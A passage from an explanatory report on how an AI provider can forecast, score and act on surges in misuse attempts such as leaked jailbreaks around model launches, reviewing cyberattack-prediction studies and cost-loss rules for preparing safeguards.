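The case for 32% is that surges really are more likely in launch weeks. If launches had no effect, the chance that at least four of the six surges would fall in the ten launch weeks is about one in 1,600. Most of the 104 weeks had no launch, so the prior pulls the estimate towards a rate that is almost certainly too low for launch weeks. The case for 19% is that when a type of event has an unusually high surge rate, part of that rate is probably due to chance. A forecaster who compares several types and picks out the one at 40% should expect a lower rate in its next ten cases.

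If the true rate is either 40% or 23%, it would take 30 to 35 more launches on average before the results favoured the true rate over the other by ten to one. At five launches a year, that is six or seven years.

Using data from other companies would be quicker. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings*, a paper on monitoring sick leave, fits one negative binomial model to all sites and gives each site its own level. AI providers could pool their launches in the same way. If surges had followed 12 of 60 launches elsewhere, the provider could centre its ten-week prior on 20% instead of 5.8%. The launch rate would then be (4 + 2) / 20, or 30%, and the forecast about 24%. This prior is better than the overall rate because it comes from other launches, although another company's users and safeguards may be quite different.

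Whichever method the provider chooses, it has to issue a single probability before the week begins, because nobody can score a range against one week's outcome. It can add that launch rates of 12% to 74% would give forecasts of 10% to 59%. It should also state the 80%, since a delay would lower the forecast to 2% even if the rest of the calculation is good.

### Unscheduled events

The provider can't put a leaked jailbreak on the calendar, but it can estimate how often one arrives. Suppose that the 94 weeks without a launch contained 12 unscheduled events that staff had rated "high" for expected attention, each in a different week, and that both surges in those weeks followed one of them. If such events arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a given week is:

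1 − exp(−12 / 94) = 12%

The chance of a surge given such an event is 2 in 12, or 17%. Multiplying this by the chance of the event gives 2%. This matches the rate of surges in weeks without a launch because it comes from the same weeks, so adding it to the forecast would count the same surges twice. Separating the two probabilities is useful when an event happens, because the forecast for a week without a launch then rises from 2% to 17%, or to 12% with the same ten-week prior as before.

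The arrival rate is probably not steady, since people look hardest for jailbreaks just after a launch. The provider should estimate a separate rate for launch weeks if it has data from enough of them. The day of a leak also matters, because a leak on Saturday leaves only two days of the forecast week, and most of the extra attempts may fall in the next one.

Some kinds of events won't appear in the log, but the provider shouldn't give them a probability of zero. If nobody has stolen and published a model's safety filter in 104 weeks, the true rate could still be almost 3% a week, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

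### Updating on a signal from a forum

On the evening of Sunday 7 March, a new jailbreak receives more than 500 votes on a forum within six hours. The provider can update its forecast with a likelihood ratio, which compares how often this signal appears before surges with how often it appears otherwise. In the log, it came before three of the six surge weeks and 14 of the 98 other weeks:

likelihood ratio = (3 / 6) / (14 / 98) = 3.5

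The ratio multiplies the odds, which are the probability of a surge divided by the probability of no surge. A forecast of 19% means odds of 0.19 / 0.81, or 0.235. Multiplying by 3.5 gives odds of 0.82, which is a probability of 45%. Without a popular post, the ratio would be (3 / 6) / (84 / 98), or 0.58, and the forecast would fall from 19% to 12%.

But the 45% is too high, because forums are busier before launches and the forecast already includes the launch. If the signal appeared before three of the four launch weeks with a surge and three of the six without one, the ratio for launch weeks is 0.75 / 0.5, or only 1.5. That raises the launch rate from 23% to 31% and the whole forecast from 19% to about 25%. These numbers are also fragile. If the signal had preceded two of the four surges instead of three, the ratio would have been 1 and the post would not have changed the forecast.

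Data on software flaws show how large this double counting can be. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, studied 25,159 flaws, of which attackers exploited 3.7% within a year of publication. The share was 16.5% for flaws with published exploit code and 37.1% for flaws with "weaponized" code, meaning an attack built into a ready-made hacking tool. Taken separately, these figures imply that published code multiplies the odds of exploitation by about 8 and weaponized code by about 17, and multiplying the two effects together would give a factor of 138.

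When Jacobs and colleagues estimated the effects jointly, the two signals multiplied the odds by only 4.5 and 7.4, or by 33 together. The signals overlap with each other and with other features in the model, such as which company made the software. Multiplying the separately estimated factors would have exaggerated the combined effect about fourfold.

A provider with only six past surges in its data can't estimate the effects of many signals at once. It can group signals that probably have the same origin, such as a forum post, its copies on other forums and the news story about it, and use only the most informative signal from each group.

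A signal must also come before the surge to be useful. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) found that attackers had used 75.73% of the flaws whose exploits were for sale on the black market, but warned against concluding that any flaw seen there has a 75% chance of exploitation. Sellers may add an exploit because attacks with it are already succeeding. Similarly, a jailbreak might collect its 500 votes because thousands of people have already used it.

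### When people should overrule the model

Sales forecasters often make their models' results worse by adjusting them. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies and found that staff had changed 75% of them on average. Large changes tended to help, presumably because people made them only for good reasons, while small ones mostly wasted time. Upward changes did worse than downward ones, and at three of the companies more than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction.

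*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a later analysis of about 147,000 sales forecasts, found that adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. It found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the model lacked. Sales staff may raise forecasts out of optimism, which wouldn't apply to misuse attempts, but a security team could have its own reasons to overestimate them. *Incorporating external factors into time series forecasts* (De Baets and Harvey, 2023), a review, reaches a similar conclusion about external events, describing unaided judgement as generally flawed and inconsistent.

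OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of a forecasting textbook, advises changing a forecast only when the forecaster has important information that the forecasting model doesn't include. An AI system's new ability is that kind of information if it has no precedent. Suppose the AI model due on 9 March can clone a voice from a short recording, which none of the ten earlier launches could do. Data from those launches would then be little help in predicting how many people will try to impersonate someone. Precedents from other AI systems may not settle the question either, since a surge followed only the second of Grok's two image-editing launches in 2025.

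A vague feeling that users have been restless lately isn't a reason to adjust the probability, because the baseline already includes recent counts. Neither is the harm a missed surge could do. At one of the four companies Fildes and Goodwin studied, a retailer, staff raised sales forecasts so that shops wouldn't run out of stock. The average error of those forecasts was 32% before they were raised and 65% after. A manager who wants extra reviewers in launch week should argue for them separately, without changing the probability.

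For the voice model, three colleagues could each write down a probability before discussing it, and the provider could use the middle one. To discourage tinkering, it could also reject any change of less than ten percentage points. The record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Monday 1 March 2027, 10:00 |
| Model's forecast | 19% |
| Individual estimates | 30%, 35% and 50% |
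| Adjusted forecast | 35% |
| Reason | First launch with voice cloning |
| Test of the reason | More than a quarter of the week's flags involve cloned voices |

The provider keeps both the 19% and the 35% so that it can later score them against the same outcome and see whether its adjustments help. The last row helps the provider identify lucky guesses. If attempts surged but hardly any involved cloned voices, the 35% would score better even though the reason for it was wrong.

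## Testing a forecast, and how earlier systems scored

The invented provider has recorded two probabilities of a surge in misuse attempts during its launch week, 19% from the model and 35% from its staff. It will know on Monday 15 March 2027 whether a surge happened, but one week can't show which forecast was better. The provider needs a score it can average over many forecasts, and a simple baseline forecast whose average score it can use for comparison. Several published systems for predicting cyberattacks look much weaker when compared with such a baseline.

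### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a surge happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if attempts surge | Score if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | (0.19 − 1)² = 0.66 | (0.19 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| 35% | (0.35 − 1)² = 0.42 | (0.35 − 0)² = 0.12 |

Forecasters can expect their best score, which is the lowest, when they report the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes the chance is 35% can expect an average score of 0.228 by saying so, compared with 0.253 for saying 19% and 0.250 for saying 50%.

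The average is hard to interpret when surges are rare. The provider had six surges in 104 weeks, so a forecaster who said 0% every week would have averaged 6 / 104, or 0.058, which looks excellent. Saying 5.8% every week, the overall rate, would have averaged 0.054. A skill score shows how much better a forecast is than a baseline like that:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast / Brier score of the baseline)

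A skill of 0 means that the forecast is no better than the baseline, and a perfect forecast has a skill of 1.

### Holding out whole launches

A model looks better than it is if the provider tests it on the same weeks it was trained on. Four of the ten past launches brought a surge, so a forecast of 40% for each would have scored 0.24 on average. But nobody could have made that forecast at the time, because the 40% is calculated from the outcomes it is supposed to predict.

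The provider can instead hide one launch, estimate the rate from everything else, forecast the hidden launch, and repeat this for all ten. When it hides a launch that brought a surge, three surges in nine launches remain, so the forecast is 33% and the score 0.44. When it hides one that didn't, the forecast is 44% and the score 0.20. The earlier choice between the raw launch rate and one pulled towards the overall rate can be tested in the same way:

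| Method | Average score on hidden launches | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of surges in the other 103 weeks | 0.364 | 0 |
| Launch rate with ten imaginary weeks added | 0.302 | 0.17 |
| Raw launch rate | 0.296 | 0.19 |

Both launch rates are higher than the overall rate. The difference between the two launch rates is far too small to use for choosing between 32% and 19%, since one more launch could reverse it.

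When testing a forecast, the provider should hold out whole launches from the training data rather than random days. A surge lasts several days, so a model trained on the counts for Tuesday and Thursday of launch week can estimate Wednesday's without having learned anything about launches. The same jailbreak might also raise attempts in two neighbouring weeks, in which case the provider should hold out both weeks together.

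Hiding one launch at a time still allows the model to be trained on later launches when predicting earlier ones. A stricter test uses only earlier launches to predict each later one, as the provider will have to do in practice, but with ten launches it leaves only a few for scoring.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if surges follow about 20% of the forecasts of 20%, about 40% of the forecasts of 40%, and so on. Over 20 forecasts of 20%, a calibrated forecaster would see four surges on average, but anywhere from one to seven would be ordinary. At five launches a year, the provider would need four years to collect those 20 forecasts, and could still hardly tell a true rate of 20% from one of 30%.

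Calibration isn't enough either. Someone who says 5.8% every week may be perfectly calibrated but can't tell a launch week from any other.

### Precision, recall and lead time

Some systems issue warnings instead of probabilities. Precision is the share of warnings followed by a surge, and recall is the share of surges preceded by a warning. If the provider had warned before each of its ten launches, four warnings would have been right, for a precision of 40%. It would have warned of four of the six surges, for a recall of 67%.

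The share of weeks that a system gets right is useless here. The launch warnings would have been right in 96 of 104 weeks, counting quiet weeks without a warning, while never warning at all would have been right in 98. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, which ignores quiet weeks that nobody warned about:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.50 for the launch warnings, but F1 depends heavily on how common the event is. If a share r of all periods contains the event, warning every time gives a precision of r and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2r / (1 + r). That is 0.11 for the provider's surges and 0.50 for an event that happens on a third of all days, so a system with an F1 of 0.50 might be no better than one that always warns.

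The provider has to fix the lead time before scoring its forecasts. A warning on Wednesday of launch week will usually be more accurate than one from the previous Monday, because the surge may already have begun by Wednesday. If the provider averaged early and late warnings together, it could improve its score just by warning later, so it should score its seven-day and one-day forecasts separately.

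### CAUSE and its 285 signals

In the 2010s, IARPA's CAUSE programme gave researchers dated records of attacks on real companies. These rare records covered malicious emails, malware found on employees' computers, and employees' visits to malicious websites. They concern ordinary cyberattacks, not AI systems.

In *Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks* (2018), Goyal, Hossain and colleagues used records from two organisations for July 2017 to January 2018. They collected posts from about 300 dark-web and similar sites, tweets, about 70 security blogs, newly published software flaws, and traffic to ten honeypots. From these they made 285 daily series, such as the number of dark-web posts containing the word "account". They added one series at a time to two kinds of forecasting model and checked whether predicted attacks matched real ones to within about a day or a day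 and a half.

One kind of model, a standard time-series model, predicts the next count from recent counts and recent errors. For two of the six combinations of organisation and attack type, none of the 285 signals improved it. The other kind, a neural network, had F1 scores between 0.43 and 0.65 with its best signals. For malware at the second organisation, the network with its best signal and the time-series model without signals both scored 0.62. For malicious emails there, the network scored 0.43 and the time-series model without signals scored 0.32.

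Goyal and colleagues also report that some signals multiplied the baseline's F1 by more than 15. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the baseline in those cases must have scored below 0.07. They acknowledge that a small gain can look large next to such a poor baseline. The baseline was this poor mainly for visits to malicious websites, where there were few events to learn from.

The best signals also differed between the two organisations. Newly published flaws in Red Hat software helped predict visits to malicious websites at one of them, although both used Microsoft products. The connection may be real but indirect, or it may be the kind of chance match one would expect to find among 285 signals.

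### Forum sentiment in 42 comparisons

*Predicting Cyber Events by Leveraging Hacker Sentiment* (Deb, Lerman and Ferrara, 2018) tested whether hackers' moods might reveal their plans. The researchers used three automatic methods to score the tone of 432,060 posts from 113 hacking forums. They then made 42 comparisons to test whether the scores could predict three kinds of attack on two defence companies over the seven months from July 2017.

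A sentiment signal had the highest F1 in 15 of the 42 (36%), though in two of those it tied with the baseline to two decimal places. A plain time-series model or one that allowed for the day of the week came first in 23. The comparison also favoured sentiment, because it set the best of many combinations of forum and method against only a handful of alternatives. The best forum changed from month to month, so a company couldn't have known in advance which one to trust.

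For a forecaster of surges, the most useful results are those for malicious emails at the second company, because their number jumped twice:

| Month | Malicious emails | Warnings by the model with the highest F1 | Share of emails predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 24 | 49 | 67% |
| August | 57 | 55 | 53% |
| September | 179 | 70 | 30% |
| October | 71 | 125 | 87% |
| November | 426 | 104 | 16% |
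| December | 51 | 69 | 41% |
| January 2018 | 10 | 12 | 30% |

Even the best model, chosen after the results were known, missed most of both surges. One forum signal produced 579 warnings in November, but only a fifth matched an email. In December, after the surge had ended, four of the five leading models issued between 249 and 329 warnings for 51 emails. The models did well in ordinary months, missed the jump and then issued too many warnings, a pattern that an average over all seven months would hide.

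Signals can also disappear. Deb and colleagues think results for emails at the first company got worse late in the year because some key forums went offline.

### Dark-web reply networks

Sarkar, Almukaynizi and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting enterprise cyber incidents using social network analysis*, studied who replied to whom in 53 dark-web forums. They identified "experts", users who mentioned widely discussed software flaws and drew many replies, and measured how closely these experts were connected to the other people posting each day. They reasoned that experts notice something important before an attack. Their model then predicted whether a company, under the pseudonym Armstrong, would receive at least one malicious email on a given day. They trained the model on earlier months and tested it on later ones, which is a fair way to divide the data.

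The best single measure had a precision of 0.44, a recall of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.53. Random warnings scored about 0.35, but warning every day would have scored 0.52, because 32 of the 92 test days had an attack. The count of attack days comes from a longer version of the study, *Mining user interaction patterns in the darkweb to predict enterprise cyber incidents* (Sarkar, Almukaynizi and colleagues, 2019). Combining several measures raised the model's F1 to 0.56, only 0.04 above the score for warning every day.

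For malware, the best F1 was 0.47. The study lists 31 test days with an attack and 92 without, but its test period, June to August, has only 92 days. If 31 of those 92 days had an attack, warning every day would have scored 0.50 and beaten the model. If the listed numbers are right, warning every day would have scored 0.40.

The longer study adds a second company, where the model reached an F1 of 0.60 for emails. That company received malicious emails on 114 days in about five months. Issuing a warning every day of that period would have scored an F1 of about 0.85, although the share of attack days may have been lower in the part used for testing.

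Sarkar and colleagues also report a better F1 of 0.67 for weeks with more than five attacks, but a company couldn't have used the model only in those weeks because nobody knows beforehand which they will be. They also describe a 20-day period after the disclosure of a Microsoft Office flaw in April 2017, when the model correctly predicted attacks on three days and missed attacks on two others. They give an F1 of 0.46 for this period, but the stated precision of 0.26 and recall of 0.60 give 0.36. Warning every day would have scored 0.40, since attacks occurred on five of the 20 days.

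Hacker forums may still be useful for forecasting, but the published gains over a sensible baseline are small or uncertain. The three groups also worked with only two organisations each, all from the same programme and from overlapping periods, so some companies may appear in more than one study.

### Baselines that break

Any signal can look valuable when compared with a bad baseline, such as the seasonal SARIMAX model that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tried on sparse, bursty sightings of software flaws. The model smoothed away the few spikes and projected flat or falling lines, with extremely wide ranges of uncertainty. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy concluded that it was unreliable with less than 30 days of data.

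*Malware in the Future?* (2017) reports a similar result for the number of attacks that security analysts detected. A model for bursty counts, using the negative binomial distribution described earlier, predicted these counts better than the usual time-series models, which assume a normal distribution. The provider should therefore compare any forum signal with its own count regression plus the launch calendar. If adding the signal doesn't improve the forecast, the provider can stop collecting it.

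### The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) has a great advantage over the CAUSE systems because it can learn from many more cases. It began as the model by Jacobs and colleagues that predicted exploitation within a year of a flaw's publication. FIRST, an international association of security teams, now publishes the scores daily. Each score is the probability that someone will observe attackers exploiting a particular flaw in the next 30 days. The developers reported that version 3, from 2023, was 82% better than its predecessor at distinguishing exploited flaws from the rest. Version 4 came out in March 2025.

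The public catalogue of security flaws held 418,263 CVE records in November 2026, according to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy. Because there are so many flaws, anyone can test a forecast's calibration quickly. If 10,000 flaws are each given a 2% chance of being attacked within 30 days, about 200 of them should be, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about 30. A chatbot provider would need centuries of launches to get as many cases.

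However, EPSS estimates only whether attackers will use a flaw at all, so it doesn't forecast surges. A flaw that one attacker tries once counts the same as one that thousands try every day. A comparable system for AI would estimate the probability that, say, at least 100 people will use a newly posted jailbreak within 30 days. Shen and colleagues found 25 new jailbreaks a week in 2023. At that rate, a provider would have about 1,300 cases a year, a much better basis for testing than five launches. The provider would still need a second model to estimate the weekly total of misuse attempts from the jailbreaks that become widely used.

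### GreyNoise's early warnings

GreyNoise, the company behind the Ollama honeypots, claims that attacks on a vendor's firewalls, routers and similar devices often surge before the vendor discloses a new flaw, perhaps because attackers have already found the flaw and are looking for devices that have it. The claim is not about AI, but the chatbot equivalent would be that unusual probing precedes the publication of a jailbreak.

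In its 2025 report, GreyNoise counted 216 surges since September 2024. A new CVE for the same technology followed within three weeks in 50% of cases and within six weeks in 80%. In its 2026 report, GreyNoise counted 104 surges over 103 days from mid-December 2025. A disclosure by the same vendor followed within three weeks in about half of cases and within six weeks in nearly two thirds, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

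These percentages mean little unless we know how often a disclosure follows an ordinary day. If a vendor discloses flaws at random, averaging one a month, the chance of at least one disclosure in the next six weeks is 1 − exp(−42 / 30.4), or 75%, whether or not there has been an attack. The table compares GreyNoise's results with three such rates.

| | Disclosure within three weeks | Disclosure within six weeks |
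|---|---|---|
| Chance, one flaw every two months | 29% | 50% |
| Chance, one flaw a month | 50% | 75% |
| Chance, two flaws a month | 75% | 94% |
| GreyNoise's 2025 report | 50% | 80% |
| GreyNoise's 2026 report | about 50% | 65% |

The 2025 results are close to what chance would produce for a vendor with one flaw a month. GreyNoise's summary and press release don't mention a comparison with randomly chosen dates, and neither did Bob Rudis, the company's head of data science, when he explained the research on CyberWire's *The CVE countdown clock* (2025).

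Rudis did explain that the team dropped vendors such as D-Link and Linksys, either because attackers probe their products constantly or because they disclose so many flaws that no pattern was visible. GreyNoise (2025) confirms in a press release that the team searched more widely but found the pattern only for products from eight vendors. Choosing vendors because they show a pattern raises the success rate even if the pattern is accidental. According to Rudis, the roughly 200 surges also preceded fewer than 30 different CVEs, so many of the successes were repeat counts of the same disclosures.

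The 2026 report compares its results with chance. SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures* reports that the share of surges followed by a disclosure within three weeks was 36% more than chance would produce, but doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If it is relative, disclosures would follow 37% of random dates and 50% of surges. If it is in percentage points, the rate for random dates would be only 14%, which would make a surge a strong warning.

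The relative reading is more plausible. GreyNoise's *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops* reports that 68 surges preceded 33 flaws from 16 vendor families, or about one flaw per family every 50 days. At that rate, a disclosure from a given family would follow a random date within three weeks about a third of the time, even if the vendors had disclosed no other flaws.

The company says in its summary that statistical testing ruled out coincidence. To be convincing, the test would have to account for repeated surges before the same flaw, since eight of the 68 surges preceded a single flaw in Cisco equipment. It would also have to account for a common cause. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, pointed out in SC Media's *Spikes in hacker activity seen six weeks before a new CVE* that researchers tend to look for more flaws in a product after one is discovered.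 An older disclosure could therefore cause both a surge of attacks and the next disclosure, even if no attacker knew about the new flaw.

GreyNoise puts the median lead time in 2026 at 11 days, although CyberScoop's *Network ‘background noise’ may predict the next big edge-device vulnerability* gives it as nine. The median includes only surges that were followed by a disclosure, so false alarms don't lengthen it. If disclosures came at random, averaging one a month, the surges followed by one within six weeks would have a median lead time of about 14 days. GreyNoise's figure is somewhat shorter, which is mild evidence of a real effect.

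The differences between types of attack are weaker evidence. A disclosure followed 57% of the 42 surges in scanning, 56% of the 18 surges in password guessing, and 42% of the 12 surges in attempts to run code on the device. The last figure represents five surges, and if a disclosure had followed two more, it would have been the highest of the three.

The share of surges followed by a disclosure within six weeks fell from 80% to 65% between the two reports. A fall is normal when a pattern found in selected cases is tested on new ones. But the 2026 report came out on 20 April, only 24 days after its data ended, so disclosures after the latest surges may have come too late to be included. The two reports also used different sets of vendors.

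GreyNoise's statements vary in confidence. Its founder, Andrew Morris, told CyberScoop that the pattern was "like clockwork now", but in its 2026 report the company advises readers to treat the findings as hypotheses and not as "validated detection logic". GreyNoise also sells information about such surges, which is a good reason to want an independent test, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

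Outsiders could run a test because some of the warnings are public. GreyNoise's *At The Edge Clear* (2026), a free preview of a weekly report for customers, flagged surges against products from Fortinet, Cisco, Ivanti and NETGEAR in the week of 6 to 13 July. Outsiders could collect a year of these warnings, check which vendors disclosed a flaw within three weeks, and compare the results with the same vendors' disclosures after weeks without a warning. They should also count how many disclosures had no surge before them, because they can't calculate recall without that number.

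### Filter updates that pass the test

Even a careful test on hidden launches misses some errors. Suppose the provider's engineers always install a new filter on launch day, and each new filter flags more conversations than the last. Flags then jump at every launch, including the hidden ones, and the model predicts the jumps correctly by learning the engineers' schedule, without learning anything about the users. Running one version of the filter over all the conversations, as the provider did to find its past surges, removes this error.

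The bulk imports described earlier can mislead a model in the same way. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found one that added 2,523 entries to their database in one day.

If the old filter can't keep running until 14 March, the provider may have to cancel its forecast. It should set the cancellation rule in advance, because staff who decided after seeing the count would be tempted to cancel only failed forecasts.

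### Many signals, one success

If a provider tests 20 useless signals and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With 285 useless signals, the provider should expect about 14 to look significant.

Deb and colleagues searched even more widely. The 113 forums and three methods could produce up to 339 series, which they compared with attacks at delays from 0 to 30 days. For one company and three kinds of attack, that makes up to 31,500 correlations. About three would have a p-value below 0.0001 by chance if the usual assumptions held, and Deb and colleagues' list of the best signals for the second company contains 11 such correlations. But several of the 11 come from the same forum at slightly different delays. The series were also seven-day averages, so neighbouring days resemble each other, which makes accidental correlations more common than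 the p-values imply.

The inconsistent direction of the effect is another reason for doubt. Before malicious emails at that company, the tone tended to be more positive in forum 159 and more negative in forum 266. A search that accepts either direction has twice as many chances to find a correlation by accident, although hackers in different forums may really behave in opposite ways before an attack.

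Deb and colleagues tested their signals on later months, which is the right remedy as long as the signal is chosen before the test. The provider could use its logs up to the end of 2026 to choose one forum signal, write down the choice, and score only that signal on data from 2027. If it wants to try 50 signals, it should report all 50 results. It can also shuffle the dates of its past surges and repeat the whole search to see how well the best signal scores by chance.

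### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Publishing a forecast of misuse attempts can change the attempts themselves. Rudis worried that by publishing its findings, GreyNoise might have prompted attackers to stop the behavior that gave them away. If they do stop, the warnings will fail in future even if they worked in the past. A public forecast could also prompt new attempts. If the provider announced that it expected many people to try to misuse its voice cloning, some readers would get the idea from the announcement.

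Private forecasts can also prevent the surges they predict, because the provider acts on them. Suppose the provider forecasts a 40% chance of a surge in each of 20 weeks, and surges would follow in eight of them if it did nothing. Each week it blocks popular jailbreaks early, which prevents half of the surges. Only four happen, so the forecasts look twice as high as they should have been. If the provider then adds these weeks to its data, the model learns to predict 20%. The staff decide that early blocking is no longer worth the effort and stop doing it, and surges return to the old rate of 40%.

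This error affects high forecasts most, because those are the ones people act on. Low forecasts can remain well calibrated, and a provider that sees exaggeration only in its high forecasts may conclude that its model is too sensitive.

The provider should record every measure it takes, with the date, and state what each forecast assumes about those measures. "There is a 35% probability of a surge if we take no extra measures" is a different forecast from one that includes the measures. If the provider does take extra measures, it can't score the first forecast directly, because it never sees what would have happened without them.

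Random assignment solves part of the problem. The provider could introduce an early block for a randomly chosen half of its users. If users with the block make 9,000 flagged attempts and the others make 15,000, then all users would have made about 30,000 without it, which is above the threshold of 28,000, even though the actual total of 24,000 is below it. The provider would score the forecast as a success for the week without measures, and would learn that the block cut attempts by 40% among the users who had it.

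The estimate is too low if users in the two halves copy each other, because fewer attempts in one half then mean fewer in the other. The provider could reduce this error by assigning whole countries or languages instead of individuals, though it would have far fewer groups to compare. It should also limit the experiment to measures against minor misuse, since a better score would not justify withholding protection against dangerous misuse from half of its users.

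## Deciding when to act on a forecast

Whether a provider should prepare for a surge depends on the forecast, the burden of preparing and the loss that preparing would prevent. Timing also matters, because some preparations take longer than the warning allows and others work almost as well if started after the surge has begun.

### Preparations and how long they take

The invented provider issues its forecast on Monday 1 March for the week beginning 8 March. Its preparations might take this long:

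| Preparation | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Warn other providers | 1 day | Sunday 7 March |
| Tighten account checks and rate limits | 3 days | Friday 5 March |
| Schedule extra reviewers | 7 days | Monday 1 March |
| Update the filter | up to 10 days | Friday 26 February |
| Move staff from other teams | 4 weeks | Monday 8 February |

The ten days come from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which gives one to ten days for adjusting a classifier and weeks to months for responding to attacks that expose a fundamental weakness. The other times are invented. The last two preparations have to start before the forecast exists, so the provider would need a rougher forecast in early February, when it knows little more than the launch date.

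In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic moved staff to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Rate limits cap how many requests an account can send in a given time. Like account checks, they slow down scripts and distillers but do little against a crowd in which each person tries a new jailbreak twice. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because distillers had exploited these routes most often. OpenAI bans thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026, in Chinese). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* recommends rehearsing the response to account abuse, which a provider can do long before any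 forecast.

A provider can also release a risky ability in stages. Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is available only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend software. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also routed almost all biology queries to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

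Some providers can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms agreed in March 2025 to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, and may use what they receive only for safety and security. A forecast would be harder to share if it revealed an unannounced launch date. Antitrust law is another obstacle. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to stop it from deterring legitimate cooperation.

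The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing too much burdens recipients with noise. A new jailbreak that works on several companies' models is worth passing on at once, but a 19% forecast for one company's launch probably isn't.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists often use a simple rule to decide whether a probability justifies action. Suppose that preparing for launch week costs the provider 20,000 dollars, whether or not attempts surge. A surge would cost it 130,000 dollars if it hadn't prepared and 50,000 if it had. Preparing therefore avoids a loss of 80,000 dollars, but only if there is a surge. If C is the cost of preparing, L the loss avoided and p the probability of a surge, preparing pays on average when:

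p × L > C, or p > C / L

Preparing is worthwhile when the probability of a surge is above 25%, which is the 20,000-dollar cost of preparing divided by the 80,000 dollars of losses it would avoid. Dividing by the full loss of 130,000 dollars instead would lower the threshold to about 15%, and the provider would prepare too often.

The raw launch rate gave a forecast of 32%, and pulling that rate towards the overall rate gave 19%:

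| Forecast | Expected saving | Cost | Net result of preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 25,600 dollars | 20,000 dollars | gain of 5,600 dollars |
| 19% | 15,200 dollars | 20,000 dollars | loss of 4,800 dollars |

In this case, whether the provider prepares depends on which estimate it uses. If the threshold were 10% or 50%, both estimates would lead to the same decision, so the provider would not need to choose between them. The staff's adjusted forecast of 35% is also above the 25% threshold, so a manager who trusts their judgement about voice cloning would prepare.

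Choosing the wrong estimate wouldn't be very expensive, because both are close to the threshold. If the provider considers them equally plausible, their average is 25.5%, and preparing gains 400 dollars on average. If the provider knew which was right, it would prepare only in the 32% case and gain 2,800 dollars on average (half of 5,600). Finding out which is right is therefore worth at most 2,400 dollars for this launch, which wouldn't pay for much research.

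It may be more useful to decide on each preparation separately. Suppose extra reviewers cost 5,000 dollars and avoid 50,000 of the loss, while tighter account checks cost 15,000 and avoid the other 30,000. The thresholds are then 10% for the reviewers and 50% for the checks. Both forecasts, 32% and 19%, fall between these thresholds, so the provider should schedule the reviewers and not tighten the account checks.

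L is usually the hardest number to estimate, because a forecast of attempts doesn't include how harmful they will be. For jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily people can find it. In one example, a jailbroken model discovers the Log4Shell flaw. That discovery would have been severe in December 2021, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A provider could use such a scale to assign a larger L to more severe jailbreaks, although the levels aren't amounts of money.

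### Deciding now or waiting

*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, by Jewson, Scher and Messori, extends the cost-loss rule to cases where a better forecast is coming. The invented provider is in that position because its launch has a 20% chance of slipping. Suppose it will know by Friday 5 March whether the launch will slip, and that preparing at such short notice would cost 22,000 dollars instead of 20,000.

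Under the higher estimate, a confirmed launch has a 40% chance of being followed by a surge. Preparing after confirmation then saves 32,000 dollars on average, for a net gain of 10,000. The launch has an 80% chance of going ahead, so waiting for confirmation gains 8,000 dollars on average, compared with 5,600 for preparing on Monday. Under the lower estimate, even a confirmed launch has only a 23% chance of being followed by a surge, so the provider shouldn't prepare on either day.

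Waiting makes sense only for preparations that can still be ready in time. If reviewers need a week's notice, the provider has to decide whether to schedule them at least a week before the expected surge.

### False alarms

A threshold of 25% produces many false alarms even when the forecasts are well calibrated. If the provider prepares for five launches a year, each with a 32% chance of a surge, it should expect to prepare unnecessarily three or four times. These false alarms are acceptable because the rule already accounts for the burden of unnecessary preparation. But the provider may have left out part of that burden, especially the part that falls on its users.

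Suppose the 20,000 dollars covers only staff time, and a stricter filter wrongly refuses another 0.05% of the week's 140 million conversations, or 70,000. If each refusal costs the provider ten cents in lost business, the total cost rises to 27,000 dollars and the threshold to 34%. The provider should then not prepare even if the forecast is 32%.

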